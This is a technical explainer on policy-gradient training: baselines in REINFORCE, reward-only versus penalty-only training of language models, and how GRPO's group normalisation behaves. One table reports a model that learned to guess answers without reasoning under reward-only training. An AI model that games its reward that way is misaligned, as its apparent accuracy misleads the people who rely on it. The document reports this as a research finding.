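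### What the theorems assume

Robertson, Chu and colleagues, in *REINFORCE Converges to Optimal Policies with Any Learning Rate*, extended the guarantees from bandits to tasks with a limited number of steps. Liu and colleagues adapted that proof to baselines that change during training.

| Work | Problem | Step size | Rewards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* | Bandits | Constant | No two actions have the same average reward | Converges to the best policy at a rate of 1/t |
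| *Small steps no more* | Bandits | Any constant | No two actions have the same average reward | Converges with probability 1 |
| Robertson and colleagues | Tasks with a limited number of steps | Any constant | Ties allowed | Converges to the best policy |
| Liu and colleagues | Several bandits that share one best action | Any constant | One action is strictly best | Converges with probability 1 for any bounded baseline |

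In a bandit, a constant baseline only shifts every reward by the same amount, so it hardly needs its own theorem, but the value baseline does need one because it changes with the policy.

Liu and colleagues first prove that the learner keeps drawing every action. Suppose it stopped drawing some action a. The probabilities of a in all later rounds would then add up to a finite number. Each of these rounds moves a's logit by at most a fixed multiple of a's probability, so that logit would settle at a finite value. The probability of a could then go to zero only if another logit grew without limit. The softmax update leaves the sum of the logits unchanged, so a third logit would have to fall without limit. The learner would have to keep drawing that third action, because otherwise its logit would settle too. But an action whose logit is far below a's is even less likely than a, so the learner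 would stop drawing it, which is a contradiction.

The rest of the proof concerns the best action's logit, which rises on average at every policy. Because the learner keeps trying every action, these average increases add up to infinity, and the noise is too small to cancel them. The only requirement on the baseline is that it keep the size of the advantage below some finite limit.

All of these results require on-policy sampling and a softmax policy. The bandit proofs also assume that each action has its own logit and that each update is the raw gradient estimate multiplied by a constant. Neither assumption holds for a neural network trained with Adam.

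### How far apart the runs can be on the way

The theorem covers the earlier experiment with two three-armed bandits, so every run eventually settles on the first arm, even though the three baselines produced sharply different policies after 100 updates. Liu and colleagues also found that larger step sizes widened the gap between the baseline that averages over both bandits and the one that averages each separately.

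A second example in the same paper compares the least noisy baseline with the value baseline under the ordinary gradient. The arms give rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 on one bandit and half as much on the other. The learner starts with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 and uses a separate baseline for each bandit. On the bandit with the higher rewards, the least noisy baseline starts at 0.704 and the value baseline at 0.82. Drawing the second arm, whose reward is 0.8, therefore at first makes that arm more likely under the least noisy baseline and less likely under the value baseline.

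| | Least noisy baseline | Value baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance at the start | 0.0423 | 0.0472 |
| Probability of the best arm after one draw of the second arm on the better-paying bandit | 0.279 | 0.547 |
| Average probability of the best arm after 1,000 updates | 0.978 | 0.9998 |
| Runs that still favoured the second arm | 2.2% | None |

These averages come from 20,000 runs with each baseline. The step size of 10 is extreme, and with small steps the two baselines' results would stay much closer together. The learner takes longer to recover from bad draws with the less noisy baseline, but neither baseline can trap it forever, and the natural gradient doesn't cause the difference.

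### Steps backwards near the best policy

The baseline also affects how a learner behaves late in training. Liu and colleagues prove that in a single bandit with fixed rewards, after some point every update to a learner with the value baseline makes the best action more likely, whichever action it draws. Without a baseline, if any worse action has a positive reward, the probability of the best action falls infinitely often.

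In the three-action problem, with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 for X, Y and Z, that point is a probability of 0.7 for X, according to the proof. Above that probability, the policy's average reward exceeds 0.7, so X has a positive advantage and Y and Z have negative ones. The table shows one update from probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 with a step size of 1.

| Sampled action | Chance | Probability of X afterwards, value baseline | Probability of X afterwards, no baseline |
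|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.901 | 0.913 |
| Y | 0.05 | 0.925 | 0.767 |
| Z | 0.05 | 0.966 | 0.900 |
| Average | | 0.905 | 0.905 |

Without a baseline, the learner gains a little on most draws and loses a lot on an occasional draw of Y. It still converges because it draws Y less often as training continues.

A value baseline loses this property when it averages over situations with different rewards. In the two-bandit experiment, the best arm's reward is 1 on the easy bandit and 0.4 on the hard one, so the shared average approaches 0.7 as the learner improves. Drawing the best arm on the hard bandit then gives an advantage of about −0.3 and makes that arm less likely. Drawing the second arm on the easy bandit, where its reward is 0.9, reinforces the wrong choice. Late in training, about half of all updates move the policy away from the best arm, though by ever smaller amounts. With a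 separate baseline for each bandit, every update eventually moves the policy toward the best arm.

### Sharing a learned baseline across environments

Larger systems learn the baseline with a neural network called a critic, which predicts future reward. Developers often train one policy on many versions of a task, such as different levels of a game, with a single critic for all of them. Liu and colleagues tested whether it helps to give the critic, but not the policy, the identity of the current version. They used PPO throughout and tried two critic designs. FiLM adjusts the critic's internal features for each version, and multihead gives each version its own output.

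In BipedalWalker, a simulated robot learns to walk over uneven ground. Training used 100 terrains, 90 of them hard, and testing used 100 new ones with the same mix. Procgen is a set of 16 arcade games with generated levels. Training used 200 levels of each game, and testing used 600 new ones.

| Critic | BipedalWalker, average return on new terrains | Procgen, return on new levels relative to the shared critic |
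|---|---|---|
| Shared | 90.7 | 100% |
| FiLM | 155.6 | 121.2% |
| Multihead | 190.4 | 140.8% |

The Procgen averages hide wide differences between games. The multihead critic doubled the return in Bossfight, from 4.44 to 8.97, but did slightly worse than the shared critic in Heist and Plunder.

Several controls support the idea that the critic's information matters. On BipedalWalker, a shared critic with about five times as many parameters did no better than the original. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the separate outputs helped when the two versions had different gravity but made no systematic difference when gravity was the same. They also stopped helping when the program sent every sample to the same output.

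These controls don't isolate the effect of the baseline. A critic given the version also reduces noise, as Liu and colleagues show in their own calculations, so the better returns could come from less noise as well as from fewer misdirected updates. The critic is also more than a baseline here, because the runs combined PPO with Generalized Advantage Estimation (GAE), which replaces part of the observed future reward with the critic's predictions for later states. Those states depend on the action just taken, so prediction errors can change the average update, which a valid baseline cannot do.

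The paper's formula for GAE gives the size of this second effect. With the settings used on BipedalWalker, the shared critic's errors about later states have a combined weight of up to 0.83, compared with 1 for its error about the current state. On Procgen the combined weight reaches 0.98. Errors with opposite effects may partly cancel. We can't tell from these experiments how much of the improvement comes from the baseline alone. The bandit simulations do isolate the baseline's contribution, because they use the critic's prediction only as a baseline.

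### A reward cliff and adaptive step sizes

Bad steps do the most harm where a small change in behaviour removes all reward. *Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) studied a program that bids in five auctions per episode against a rival that always bids 5. The winner pays its own bid, so the most profitable bids lie just above 5. If the program loses all five auctions, it earns zero.

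Without a baseline, a batch of episodes with zero reward produces no update. A step that pushes nearly all bids below 5 can therefore leave the learner with almost nothing to learn from. With a positive baseline, losing episodes make the bids that led to them less likely, which helps as long as the learner still wins sometimes. Once it has stopped winning, penalizing a low bid doesn't reliably shift the policy towards higher ones.

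The training curves give this account some support. With plain gradient steps, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a smooth output function, reward repeatedly dropped without a baseline and stayed much steadier with one. But outcomes at the end of training were nearly the same. The table counts the runs whose average reward over the last 100 updates was at least 5, out of a maximum of 25. Each row covers nine runs, three at each of three step sizes.

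| Type of step | Output function | High reward, no baseline | High reward, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | ReLU, which has a flat region at zero | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Plain | Smooth | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Adam | Smooth | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Nearly fixed length | ReLU | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Nearly fixed length | Smooth | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The baseline steadied training at one learning rate but did not fix the runs that failed at others. The update rule mattered far more. The last two rows use an adaptive rule that divides each gradient by its length, so almost every update moves the parameters the same distance. This prevents occasional huge steps, which are also the main thing a noise-reducing baseline prevents.

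If every step has the same length, the choice of baseline matters only when it changes the direction of the step. In the two-action problem at p = 0.2, suppose the learner averages its estimate over 50 draws and then moves θ a fixed distance in the direction of that average. With b = 0.5 it always moves towards B. With b = 0 it does so unless all 50 draws are A, which happens about once in 70,000 batches, so the two learners are practically identical. With b = −10, only 56% of batches move θ towards B.

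In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, the length in the adaptive rule also includes the gradient of the network that learns the baseline, which leaves a smaller part of each step for the policy. This may be why learning was slower with a baseline at the smallest setting of the last row, where one run stayed at low reward.

### What the guarantee is worth after a few hundred updates

Liu and colleagues also prove that after T updates, the average gap between the policy's reward and the best possible reward is at most a constant times log T / T. But the constant and the number of updates before the bound applies depend on the baseline and the randomness of the run, so a developer can't use the result to decide how long to train.

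The two-action problem with a step size of 1 illustrates how long the wait can be. If a learner starts at p = 0.5 with b = 0.5, every draw raises θ, and p is above 0.97 after 100 updates, whichever actions it draws. The outcome is very different with b = −10.

| Rounds with b = −10 | Share of learners that have never drawn B |
|---|---|
| 10 | 48% |
| 100 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 16% |

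All of these learners will eventually draw B and converge to it, but the share that hasn't yet drawn B halves only when the number of rounds grows about a thousandfold. After 100 updates, the learners that have drawn only A choose B less than once in a thousand rounds, so someone who stopped training then would see no difference between them and a learner that was permanently stuck.

Smaller steps shorten the wait for the first draw of B. With b = −10 and a step size of 0.1, each draw of A lowers θ by p, the same amount as with b = −1 and a step size of 1. The share of learners that never draw B in 100 rounds then falls from 41% to 0.6%.

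## Is penalising the wrong answer the same as rewarding the right one?

Penalising wrong answers gives the same update on average as rewarding right ones, as long as every wrong answer gets the same penalty and the learner samples from its own current policy. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one is plain REINFORCE with a baseline of b = 0. Giving 0 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one subtracts 1 from both rewards, which is the same as setting b = 1. Individual updates still differ greatly, and language models trained only on rewards have turned out differently from those trained only on penalties.

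### With two options

In the two-action problem, B is right, A is wrong, and p is the probability of B. With a step size of 1, the two schemes compare as follows.

| | Reward only (b = 0) | Penalty only (b = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for B and for A | 1 and 0 | 0 and −1 |
| θ changes when the learner draws | B (probability p) | A (probability 1 − p) |
| Size of the change | +(1 − p) | +p |
| Average change | p(1 − p) | p(1 − p) |
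| Variance | p(1 − p)³ | p³(1 − p) |
| Variance at p = 0.1 | 0.0729 | 0.0009 |
| Variance at p = 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.0729 |

Neither learner ever moves towards A. At p = 0.1, the reward-only learner moves by 0.9 in one round out of ten on average, while the penalty-only learner moves by 0.1 in nine out of ten. At p = 0.9, the two learners' figures are reversed. The signal is therefore steadier with penalties when a learner is usually wrong and with rewards when it is usually right.

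Rare events produce the biggest steps, which some developers treat as an advantage. *Beyond Variance* (2026), a different paper from *Beyond variance reduction*, trains a language model on pairs of prompts. Each pair combines a hard prompt, whose rare successes give strong positive signals, with an easy one, whose rare failures give strong negative signals.

The noise is visible in the learning curves. We can calculate how many rounds a learner needs if it starts at p = 0.1 with a step size of 1.

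| | Reward only | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|
| Learners that haven't moved after 10 rounds | 35% | About 1 in 10 billion |
| Rounds to reach p = 0.5, average | 17 | 14 |
| Rounds to reach p = 0.5, standard deviation | 11 | 2 |
| Rounds to reach p = 0.9, average | 30 | 31 |

The reward-only learner starts improving late and at an unpredictable time, then improves smoothly. The penalty-only learner starts improving at once but slows down near the end, because it learns only from its mistakes, which have become rare. Both end up choosing B almost every time.

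### With three or more options

Rewards and penalties can differ in several ways that don't appear when there are only two options. One is that penalising a wrong answer may no longer single out the right one. Suppose the options are X, Y and Z, and only X is right. Rewards of 1, 0 and 0 favour X, and subtracting a baseline of b = 1 gives the equivalent rewards 0, −1 and −1. But rewards of 0, 0 and −1, which penalise only Z, are equivalent to 1, 1 and 0, so the learner has no reason to prefer X to Y, and no baseline can change that.

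Even when all wrong answers receive the same penalty, penalising one can favour another over the right answer. Suppose the learner chooses X, Y and Z with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The table gives the changes in their logits, in that order.

| Sampled action | Probability | Reward only | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (right) | 0.1 | +0.9, −0.6, −0.3 | No change |
| Y (wrong) | 0.6 | No change | +0.1, −0.4, +0.3 |
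| Z (wrong) | 0.3 | No change | +0.1, +0.6, −0.7 |
| Average | | +0.09, −0.06, −0.03 | +0.09, −0.06, −0.03 |

Rewarding X raises it and lowers both wrong answers in one step. Penalising Z raises Y, the other wrong answer, six times as much as it raises X. The average update is correct only because the learner also draws Y and is penalised for it. With only two options, penalising the wrong answer can't raise another wrong one, because all the probability it loses goes to the right answer.

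Having many wrong answers can also reverse which method is noisier. If a learner picks among ten equally likely answers, one of them right, p is again 0.1, but the total variance of the logit changes is 0.081 with rewards alone and 0.801 with penalties alone. Penalties now have about ten times the variance of rewards, whereas with two options they had 1/81 of it. If the learner is good, giving the right answer a probability of 0.9 and nine wrong ones equal shares of the rest, penalties have about 170 times the variance. *AGPO* (2026) makes a related argument about language models, attributing slow gains in single-attempt accuracy, and possible instability, under penalty-only training to the lack of a baseline that would reduce the variance.

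Rewards also have a weakness when more than one answer is right, because they can favour one right answer over another that is equally good. Suppose X and Y are both right, Z is wrong, and their probabilities are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. With rewards alone, a single draw of X changes the probabilities to 0.52, 0.19 and 0.30, making X 2.7 times as likely as Y. With penalties alone, a draw of Z changes them to 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32, and X and Y stay equally likely however often Z is drawn.

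The reward-only learner also keeps updating after it has stopped making mistakes. If it chooses only X and Y, its expected update is zero, but each draw of X still makes X more likely and Y less likely, and each draw of Y does the opposite. The gap between their logits therefore drifts randomly, and the learner can end up choosing one of them almost exclusively. Smaller steps slow this drift, because its variance per round is proportional to the square of the step size. A penalty-only learner stops updating once it stops making mistakes.

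### Language models trained on only right or only wrong answers

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested two training methods on mathematics problems. "Positive sample reinforcement" updates the model only on its correct answers, and "negative sample reinforcement" updates it only on its incorrect ones.

Let p now be the model's total probability of answering a given prompt correctly. Averaged over prompts, the loss for training on correct answers is −p, and the loss for training on incorrect answers is 1 − p, the probability of being wrong. The two losses differ by the constant 1, so their exact gradients are identical.

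The same holds for any mixture. If a right answer gets a weight of u and a wrong one a weight of −v, both weights equal (u + v)(r − b), with r = 1 or 0 and b = v/(u + v). The expected update is then (u + v)∇p. Changing the balance between reward and penalty on a prompt therefore changes only the baseline and the effective step size. All four of these methods have the same expected direction:

| Method | Weight on right and wrong answers | Baseline b | Expected update |
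|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1 and 0 | 0 | ∇p |
| REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 0.5 | 2∇p |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 0.1 and −1 | 0.91 | 1.1∇p |
| Incorrect answers only | 0 and −1 | 1 | ∇p |

Zhu and colleagues propose Weighted-REINFORCE at the end of their paper. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, shows that REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline (b = 0) updates the model in the same direction as ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers the model has just written.

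Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH. Each batch had 1,024 prompts with eight answers per prompt. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 shows whether the model can still solve a problem given many attempts. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in percent.

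| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

The model never rewarded for correct answers gained more than 12 points in single-attempt accuracy on MATH, nearly as much as the model trained with GRPO, and kept its full range of solutions. The model trained only on correct answers improved at one and two attempts, but with four or more it solved fewer MATH problems than the untrained model. The AIME figures at 256 attempts, 43.3% and 53.3%, deserve less weight because they represent 13 and 16 problems out of 30.

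Entropy on held-out problems followed the same pattern. It stayed close to the untrained model's level with penalties alone, fell quickly with rewards alone, and was in between with PPO and GRPO.

The result was starker for Qwen3-4B, which Zhu and colleagues trained and tested with its long-reasoning "thinking" mode off. Training with penalties alone brought its MATH accuracy to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it scores with thinking on, and GRPO reached 93.9%. Training with rewards alone didn't improve on the untrained model and made pass@k significantly worse on MATH and on AMC23, a smaller set of competition problems.

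### Which details break the equivalence?

Even with a perfect implementation, the two runs would separate after the first step, and the random drift among right answers would reduce the reward-only model's diversity. The training also departs from the theorem's conditions in ways that affect the two runs differently.

The program makes several updates per batch, so most of them use answers from a slightly older policy. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) notes that without a correction for this, subtracting a baseline may change the expected update.

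The program partly corrects for this with the ratio of new to old token probabilities, but it also clips that ratio, which brings back the problem that Han and Hu describe. Here too, clipping affects rewards and penalties unequally. With the limit of 0.2 that Zhu and colleagues used, a reward stops acting on a token once its probability has risen by 20%, and a penalty stops once it has fallen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.95 can't rise by 20%, so only its penalties can reach the limit. Zhu and colleagues argue that clipping preserves the direction of the update, which is true for each token on its own, but dropping some tokens and keeping others can change the direction of the sum.

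Another departure is easy to miss. In the paper's formulas, the update for each answer is an average over its T tokens, which multiplies the weight of the whole answer by 1/T. Since T depends on the answer, the two expected updates are no longer equal, even with perfectly fresh samples:

reward-only update − penalty-only update = ∇E[1/T]

The right-hand side points towards shorter answers, so reward-only training pushes the model more strongly towards them than penalty-only training does, regardless of correctness.

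Both runs included the same small entropy bonus, and neither included a penalty for moving away from the starting model. PPO and GRPO did include that penalty, so this difference affects only the comparisons with them. Zhu and colleagues also had to switch off the usual normalisation of advantages, because when every answer in use has a reward of −1, subtracting the average leaves zero and the model learns nothing.

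The paper's analysis of single tokens also doesn't match the loss used in training. The analysis differentiates the token's probability π, which makes the push on a wrong token proportional to π(1 − π). The training loss uses a probability ratio instead, which makes the push proportional to 1 − π at the first update. For a wrong token with a probability of 0.01, the push under the training loss is 100 times larger. Zhu and colleagues' claim that penalties barely disturb tokens the model already gives a high probability holds under both formulas. But the analysis makes penalties on rare tokens look almost negligible, while in training they are close to full strength.

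### Does the result hold elsewhere?

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that negative-only training, which only penalises wrong answers, works mainly when a model is already strong at the task. The paper compared a Qwen and a Llama model on mathematics and logic puzzles, using pass@k before training to measure how well each model suited each task. On unfamiliar tasks, negative-only training produced little learning, even where standard training succeeded. On SynLogic, a set of synthetic puzzles, standard training with rewards for correct answers raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 1.5% to 42.6%. Negative-only training did help keep entropy stable, but this didn't always improve accuracy.

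Penalties help a language model most when it already leans towards good solutions, because much of the probability taken from a wrong answer then goes to them. Otherwise, most of it goes to other wrong answers, of which there are a vast number. With only two options, penalties instead work best for a learner that is usually wrong.

In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on three models and disputed how far the original finding generalises. They compared training on only right answers and training on only wrong answers with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO that uses both.

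| Model | Correct answers only | Incorrect answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reward rose, but less than with both | Reward rose, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reward fell sharply, then recovered as the model learned to guess without reasoning | Reward fluctuated, and the output became garbled |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning got worse | Reasoning got worse |

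Penalties alone matched DAPO at 32 attempts only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the two models in the original study. Entropy again fell rapidly under rewards alone and was higher under penalties alone. The batch sizes Tang and colleagues stated imply 16 updates per batch, so their runs were further from the theorem's conditions than a strictly on-policy test would be.

Answers became shorter with rewards alone and longer with penalties alone. The averaging over tokens in Zhu and colleagues' formulas would produce this difference, but DAPO weights all tokens equally. If the rewards-only and penalties-only runs also weighted tokens equally, the averaging can't explain the lengths in this study. Tang and colleagues suggest that rewards favour the most direct route to an answer, while penalties remove bad steps without favouring short solutions.

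They also tried intermediate mixtures on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, multiplying the advantages of right or wrong answers by factors from 0.2 to 5. The results depended mostly on the ratio between the two, so doubling the rewards had much the same effect as halving the penalties. This is probably because the optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels any factor common to all gradients. Validation scores were highest when the penalties had twice the relative weight of the rewards, which in effect sets the baseline somewhat above the usual group average.

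Zhu and colleagues had already reported that performance under penalties alone declined noticeably after hundreds of gradient steps. Weighted-REINFORCE, which keeps a tenth of the reward, didn't have this problem. In expectation, the small reward only makes the step slightly longer, so its benefit must come from the individual updates or the departures from on-policy training.

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, looked for the cause of such declines. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 25,000 competitive programming problems and varied the weight of the penalties by a factor of 1/δ. Weaker penalties made entropy collapse. Stronger ones kept entropy high and improved accuracy quickly, but later the reward fell and the models solved fewer problems within 100 attempts (pass@100). Entropy and pass@100 were not correlated across runs, so a model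 can have high entropy without a wide range of working solutions.

They explain this by how the weights changed. With strong penalties, up to 90% of the change in the 7-billion-parameter model was in its output layer, compared with less than 10% when rewards and penalties were balanced. The change was also nearly rank one, meaning it shifted the token logits in one fixed pattern whose strength varied with the context. Decugis and colleagues attribute this to the variety of wrong answers. When the updates from those answers are added together, their differences cancel, leaving only what they share, which is roughly a push against tokens that aren't code.

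However, the experiment doesn't isolate the sign of the signal. By the (u + v) rule, setting δ to 0.5 multiplies each prompt's expected update by 1 + p, so a prompt the model solves 90% of the time gets 1.9 times its usual weight and one it solves 10% of the time gets 1.1 times. Stronger penalties therefore also shift training towards easy prompts. The paper's entropy formula is doubtful too. It contains a first-order term for the imbalance between rewards and penalties, but with fresh samples that imbalance can affect the average first-order change in entropy on a prompt only by changing the step size. Larger steps, clipping and reused samples are more likely causes of the change in entropy.

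*EAPO* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on open-ended questions, with another language model judging the answers. In one comparison, training on good answers alone scored 0.783 and training on bad ones alone scored 0.544. In another, the gap was much narrower, at 0.738 to 0.702. *ResRL* (2026) points out that a wrong solution often shares correct steps with right ones, so penalising the whole answer also makes those steps less likely. These errors would average out with enough fresh samples, but training uses only a few answers per prompt. *ResRL* therefore removes from each penalty the part that overlaps with the model's internal representation of right answers.

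*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) reports the largest contrast. Training on correct answers alone collapsed, while training on incorrect ones alone reached 86% accuracy in a third of the steps standard training needed. But the method samples answers with the prompt and then changes their probability without it. The samples therefore don't come from the distribution whose gradient the method computes, so the theorem doesn't imply that the two runs should agree.

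### Can behaviour reveal which signal a learner received?

In a two-option test, a learner that chooses B 99% of the time could have learned to do so from rewards, penalties or any mixture of the two, so we can't tell from its final choices which were used. The average number of rounds needed to reach p = 0.9 is also nearly the same for rewards alone and penalties alone.

A record of the learning process is more informative. A reward-only learner changes its behaviour only after choosing B, and a penalty-only learner only after choosing A. An observer who sees only choices, not the probabilities behind them, needs many learners to detect this difference. If the learners start from p = 0.1, the spread in the time they take to reach even odds is a good clue, because it is about five times as wide with rewards alone as with penalties alone.

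Having more than two possible answers can help distinguish penalties from rewards even after training has ended. Suppose X and Y are both right and start out equally likely, and Z is wrong. Penalties on Z leave X and Y equally likely in every learner, whereas rewards make X more likely in some learners and Y in others, by chance. Testing many trained learners on X and Y alone would therefore show which signal was used, if the step size was large enough for the drift to show. In a language model, the corresponding sign is a loss of pass@k at large k, but this is weaker evidence because clipping, reused samples and the weighting of prompts can all affect diversity.

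None of these tests works if the learner subtracts its own average reward. With rewards of 1 and 0 the average is p, and with rewards of 0 and −1 it is p − 1. In both cases the advantage is 1 − p for a right answer and −p for a wrong one, so every update is identical. Zhu and colleagues saw a difference because they discarded either the wrong answers or the right ones, which fixed the baseline at 0 or 1.

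## What do the group average and the division by the standard deviation change in GRPO?

With right-or-wrong rewards, neither step changes the direction of GRPO's expected update on a single prompt. Subtracting the group average makes that update slightly smaller. Dividing by the standard deviation shifts weight toward prompts that the model almost always fails or almost always solves. With groups of eight answers, such a prompt gets at most 43% more weight than one the model solves half the time. Both conclusions can fail when answers earn partial credit or when an answer's reward depends on the rest of its group.

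### Eight answers to one prompt

GRPO samples G answers to a prompt and gives answer i the advantage

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where μ is the average of the G rewards and σ is their standard deviation. With rewards of 1 and 0 and k right answers, μ = k/G and σ = √(μ(1 − μ)). For G = 8 this gives:

| Right answers | μ | σ | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
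| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage, and the eight advantages always add up to zero. (They need not add up to zero over tokens, because answers differ in length.)

Adding 10 to every reward raises μ by 10 and leaves σ unchanged, so every A_i, and therefore every update, stays the same. This is true of any learner that subtracts its own average reward. In plain REINFORCE, the same shift preserves only the average update and can make single updates enormous. Because GRPO also divides by σ, multiplying all rewards by a positive number changes nothing either. So when there are only two possible rewards, their values don't matter as long as the right answer earns more.

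Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, applies this to unreliable graders. If a grader reverses its verdict with probability ε, the expected reward of an answer becomes (1 − 2ε)r + ε, a rescaled and shifted version of the true reward r. Hou argues that GRPO therefore removes the first-order effect exactly. This overstates the result, because GRPO computes σ from the grader's actual verdicts, not from their expected values. At a true success rate of 0.2 with ε = 0.1, the grader marks 26% of answers right, and in a large group the update shrinks by 27%, compared with 20% without the division by σ. Adam probably compensates for much of the shrinkage when it affects most prompts. In Hou's experiments, two runs with 10% of verdicts reversed achieved 91% and 106% of the improvement produced with an exact grader.

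### The answer's own reward

The group average includes the reward of the answer being scored, so it depends on the action and breaks the independence assumption. The damage is easy to calculate. Let b_i be the average reward of the other G − 1 answers. Then

μ = (r_i + (G − 1) b_i) / G

and subtracting this from r_i gives

r_i − μ = ((G − 1)/G) (r_i − b_i)

The baseline b_i, the average reward of the other G − 1 answers, leaves the expected update unchanged because the answers are independent of one another. Subtracting it is the method known as RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out). Subtracting the average of the whole group instead gives the RLOO advantage multiplied by (G − 1)/G. For example, if one answer in eight is right and earns a reward of 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer's advantage is 1 under RLOO and 7/8 with the group average. Each wrong answer gets −1/7 under RLOO and −1/8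 with the group average.

Before division by σ, the expected update is thus seven-eighths of the true gradient for groups of eight and half for groups of two. This factor is the same for every prompt, so a larger step size compensates for it. It would matter only if group sizes differed between prompts.

### Is the group advantage biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, compare r − μ with r − p, where p is the model's true chance of answering the prompt correctly. They look only at groups with both right and wrong answers, because a unanimous group produces no update. They find that in these mixed groups r − μ is too low on average for hard prompts (p below 0.5) and too high for easy ones. When p is below 1/G, r − μ is too low in every mixed group, because a single right answer makes μ at least 1/G.

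The mathematics is correct, but the effect comes from the selection. Over all groups, μ equals p on average, as Yang and colleagues state themselves. For a prompt with p = 0.1 and groups of eight, the average advantages are:

| | r − p | r − μ, mixed groups only | r − μ, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.9 | +0.79 | +0.79 |
| Wrong answer | −0.1 | −0.17 | −0.09 |

The last column is the first multiplied by 7/8. Right answers to hard prompts get too little credit, almost entirely because of the factor of (G − 1)/G that applies everywhere. Wrong answers get too much blame in groups that also contain a right answer, which compensates for the 48% of cases in which a wrong answer is in a group with no right one and gets no blame.

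Selecting mixed groups doesn't change the direction of a prompt's expected update either. Unanimous groups contribute zero, so leaving them out divides the average by the probability of a mixed group:

average update per mixed group = ((G − 1)/G) ∇p / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

The last bracket is 0.57 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.5, so a mixed group from the harder prompt accounts for about 1.7 times as large a share of its prompt's gradient as one from the easier prompt.

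Whether that alters the balance between prompts depends on how the program handles the unanimous groups. If it counts them as zeros, the balance stays the same. If it replaces them with groups for other prompts drawn at random, the hard prompt's larger updates exactly offset its smaller share of the retained groups, and only the overall step grows. If it keeps resampling the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, hard prompts gain weight. The selection doesn't make the model learn too little from hard prompts in any of these cases.

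Yang and colleagues propose a correction called HA-DW and report that it improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. HA-DW keeps a running estimate of the model's performance. As Decugis and colleagues formulate it, the correction strengthens rewards and weakens penalties on prompts whose group did worse than that estimate, and does the opposite on prompts whose group did better. This weighting may well be useful, but the gains aren't evidence that GRPO was following the wrong gradient on each prompt.

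### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

The leave-one-out argument holds only if the answer being scored doesn't affect the other answers' rewards. Some newer reward functions break this condition by design. For example, a developer who wants varied answers may add a bonus for differing from the rest of the group, which makes each answer's reward depend on the others.

Suppose a group contains two answers, each with a quality of 0.8, and the reward multiplies quality by 1 + 2d, where d is 1 if the answers differ and 0 if they match. Two different answers earn 2.4 each, and two copies earn 0.8 each. In both cases, each reward equals the group average, so the advantages are zero and the model gets no signal to vary its answers. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and proves the general rule. The true gradient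 of the group's average reward gives equal weight to an answer's effect on its own reward and its total effect on the others' rewards. Subtracting the group average changes the relative weight of the effect on the others to −1/(G − 1), where G is the group size, so an answer's advantage rises when it lowers the others' rewards.

For a bonus based on the difference between pairs of answers, both effects are the same size. The bonus has a weight of 2 in the true gradient and 1 − 1/(G − 1) in GRPO with groups of G answers. GRPO thus keeps none of the proper weight with groups of two, a third with groups of four and three-sevenths with groups of eight. Any fixed baseline, including zero, would keep half, so subtracting the group average is worse here than subtracting nothing.

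Gao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to match the spread of human answers on opinion questions, with two samples per question. They subtracted the group average but did not divide by σ. The squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49 with GRPO, and the model collapsed onto the majority answer. Their alternative, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's average reward, and it reduced the error to 0.08. If the bonus is symmetric, a developer can instead keep GRPO and multiply the bonus by 3 for groups of four or by 7/3 for groups of eight. This doesn't work for groups of two, because the bonus cancels completely.

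### What the division does to one group

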